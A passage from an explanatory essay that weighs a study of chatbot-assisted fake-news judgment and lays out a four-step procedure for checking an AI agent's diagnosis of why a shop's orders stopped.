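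When people used the chatbot, their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. Following it was sensible, because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong. But when people judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news held steady.

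The 15-point drop doesn't prove that the chatbot damaged people's skills. The study had no group without AI, and people may have grown bored by the third session. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point drop as a comparison with people's ability before the study, but the first measurement also came after a conversation with the chatbot.

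Rani and colleagues then compared conversations and found that when the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake news during the conversation but better on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). In MIT News, Danry contrasts AIs that "tell" with AIs that "ask" and calls the choice "very much a trade-off between speed and effort."

The comparison is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers did not assign people to assistants that either asked guiding questions or gave answers. Everyone used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce the views of people who were right, so better judges had different conversations from the start. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before using the chatbot. Rani and colleagues also looked at 21 conversational strategies,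 so one correlation as strong as 0.29 could easily appear by chance.

The idea is still worth testing properly. An assistant that asked which systems an order passes through might lead the shop engineer to the payment connection without naming it. The engineer would take longer to get an answer, but might know where to look the next time orders stopped.

### A procedure for the lost orders

The engineer could combine the most promising ideas into four steps. None of the experiments tested these steps together, and two are based mostly on inference.

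| Step | What the engineer does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record a hypothesis first | Writes down a likely cause before opening the report | Tested in short tasks: fewer wrong answers accepted, but perhaps more right ones rejected |
| Name what would disprove the answer | Writes that refused payment connections would count against the update | Inference: the similar what-if question did not reduce over-reliance |
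| Check early premises | Asks whether anything else changed when orders stopped | Partly tested: checks during a task saved time, and agents' decisive errors often came early |
| Use a source the assistant did not choose | Asks the payment company for its record of the shop's connections | Inference: addresses missing evidence, but an outside source can repeat the same mistake |

The first step would help most if the engineer suspected something other than the update. Even a wrong guess, such as a fault at the payment company, would lead them to examine the payment connection. If they already blamed the update, they would have to rely more on the second step.

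The what-if question that Ghosh and colleagues tested is only a rough guide to that second step, because it asked people to imagine a step in a plan failing, whereas the engineer would name a fact to look up. Still, their result suggests that a question can feel useful and have little effect. The engineer should write down something specific enough to find in a log, because almost any result would fit a vague statement such as "evidence of another cause".

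The third step comes before any work on the update's code. The report depends on the assumption that nothing else important changed between the update and the failure, and so does everything the engineer does next. Zhou and colleagues showed that well-placed checks can shorten a task, but they did not show that people will recognise a false assumption when they reach one.

For the fourth step, the payment company's record is better than a second summary of the shop's logs, because the agent had no part in selecting it. The record would show that the company had refused the shop's expired certificate. Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more websites were no more accurate, which is a reason to choose a source close to the event rather than simply consult more sources.

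If the four steps take 12 minutes, the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and missing the error would waste three hours, the steps save time on average only if they catch more than two-thirds of errors. If missing the error would waste ten hours, they only need to catch more than a fifth. The engineer shouldn't go through the steps for every answer, or while customers still can't pay, but should do so after reversing the update and before naming it as the cause in the incident record.
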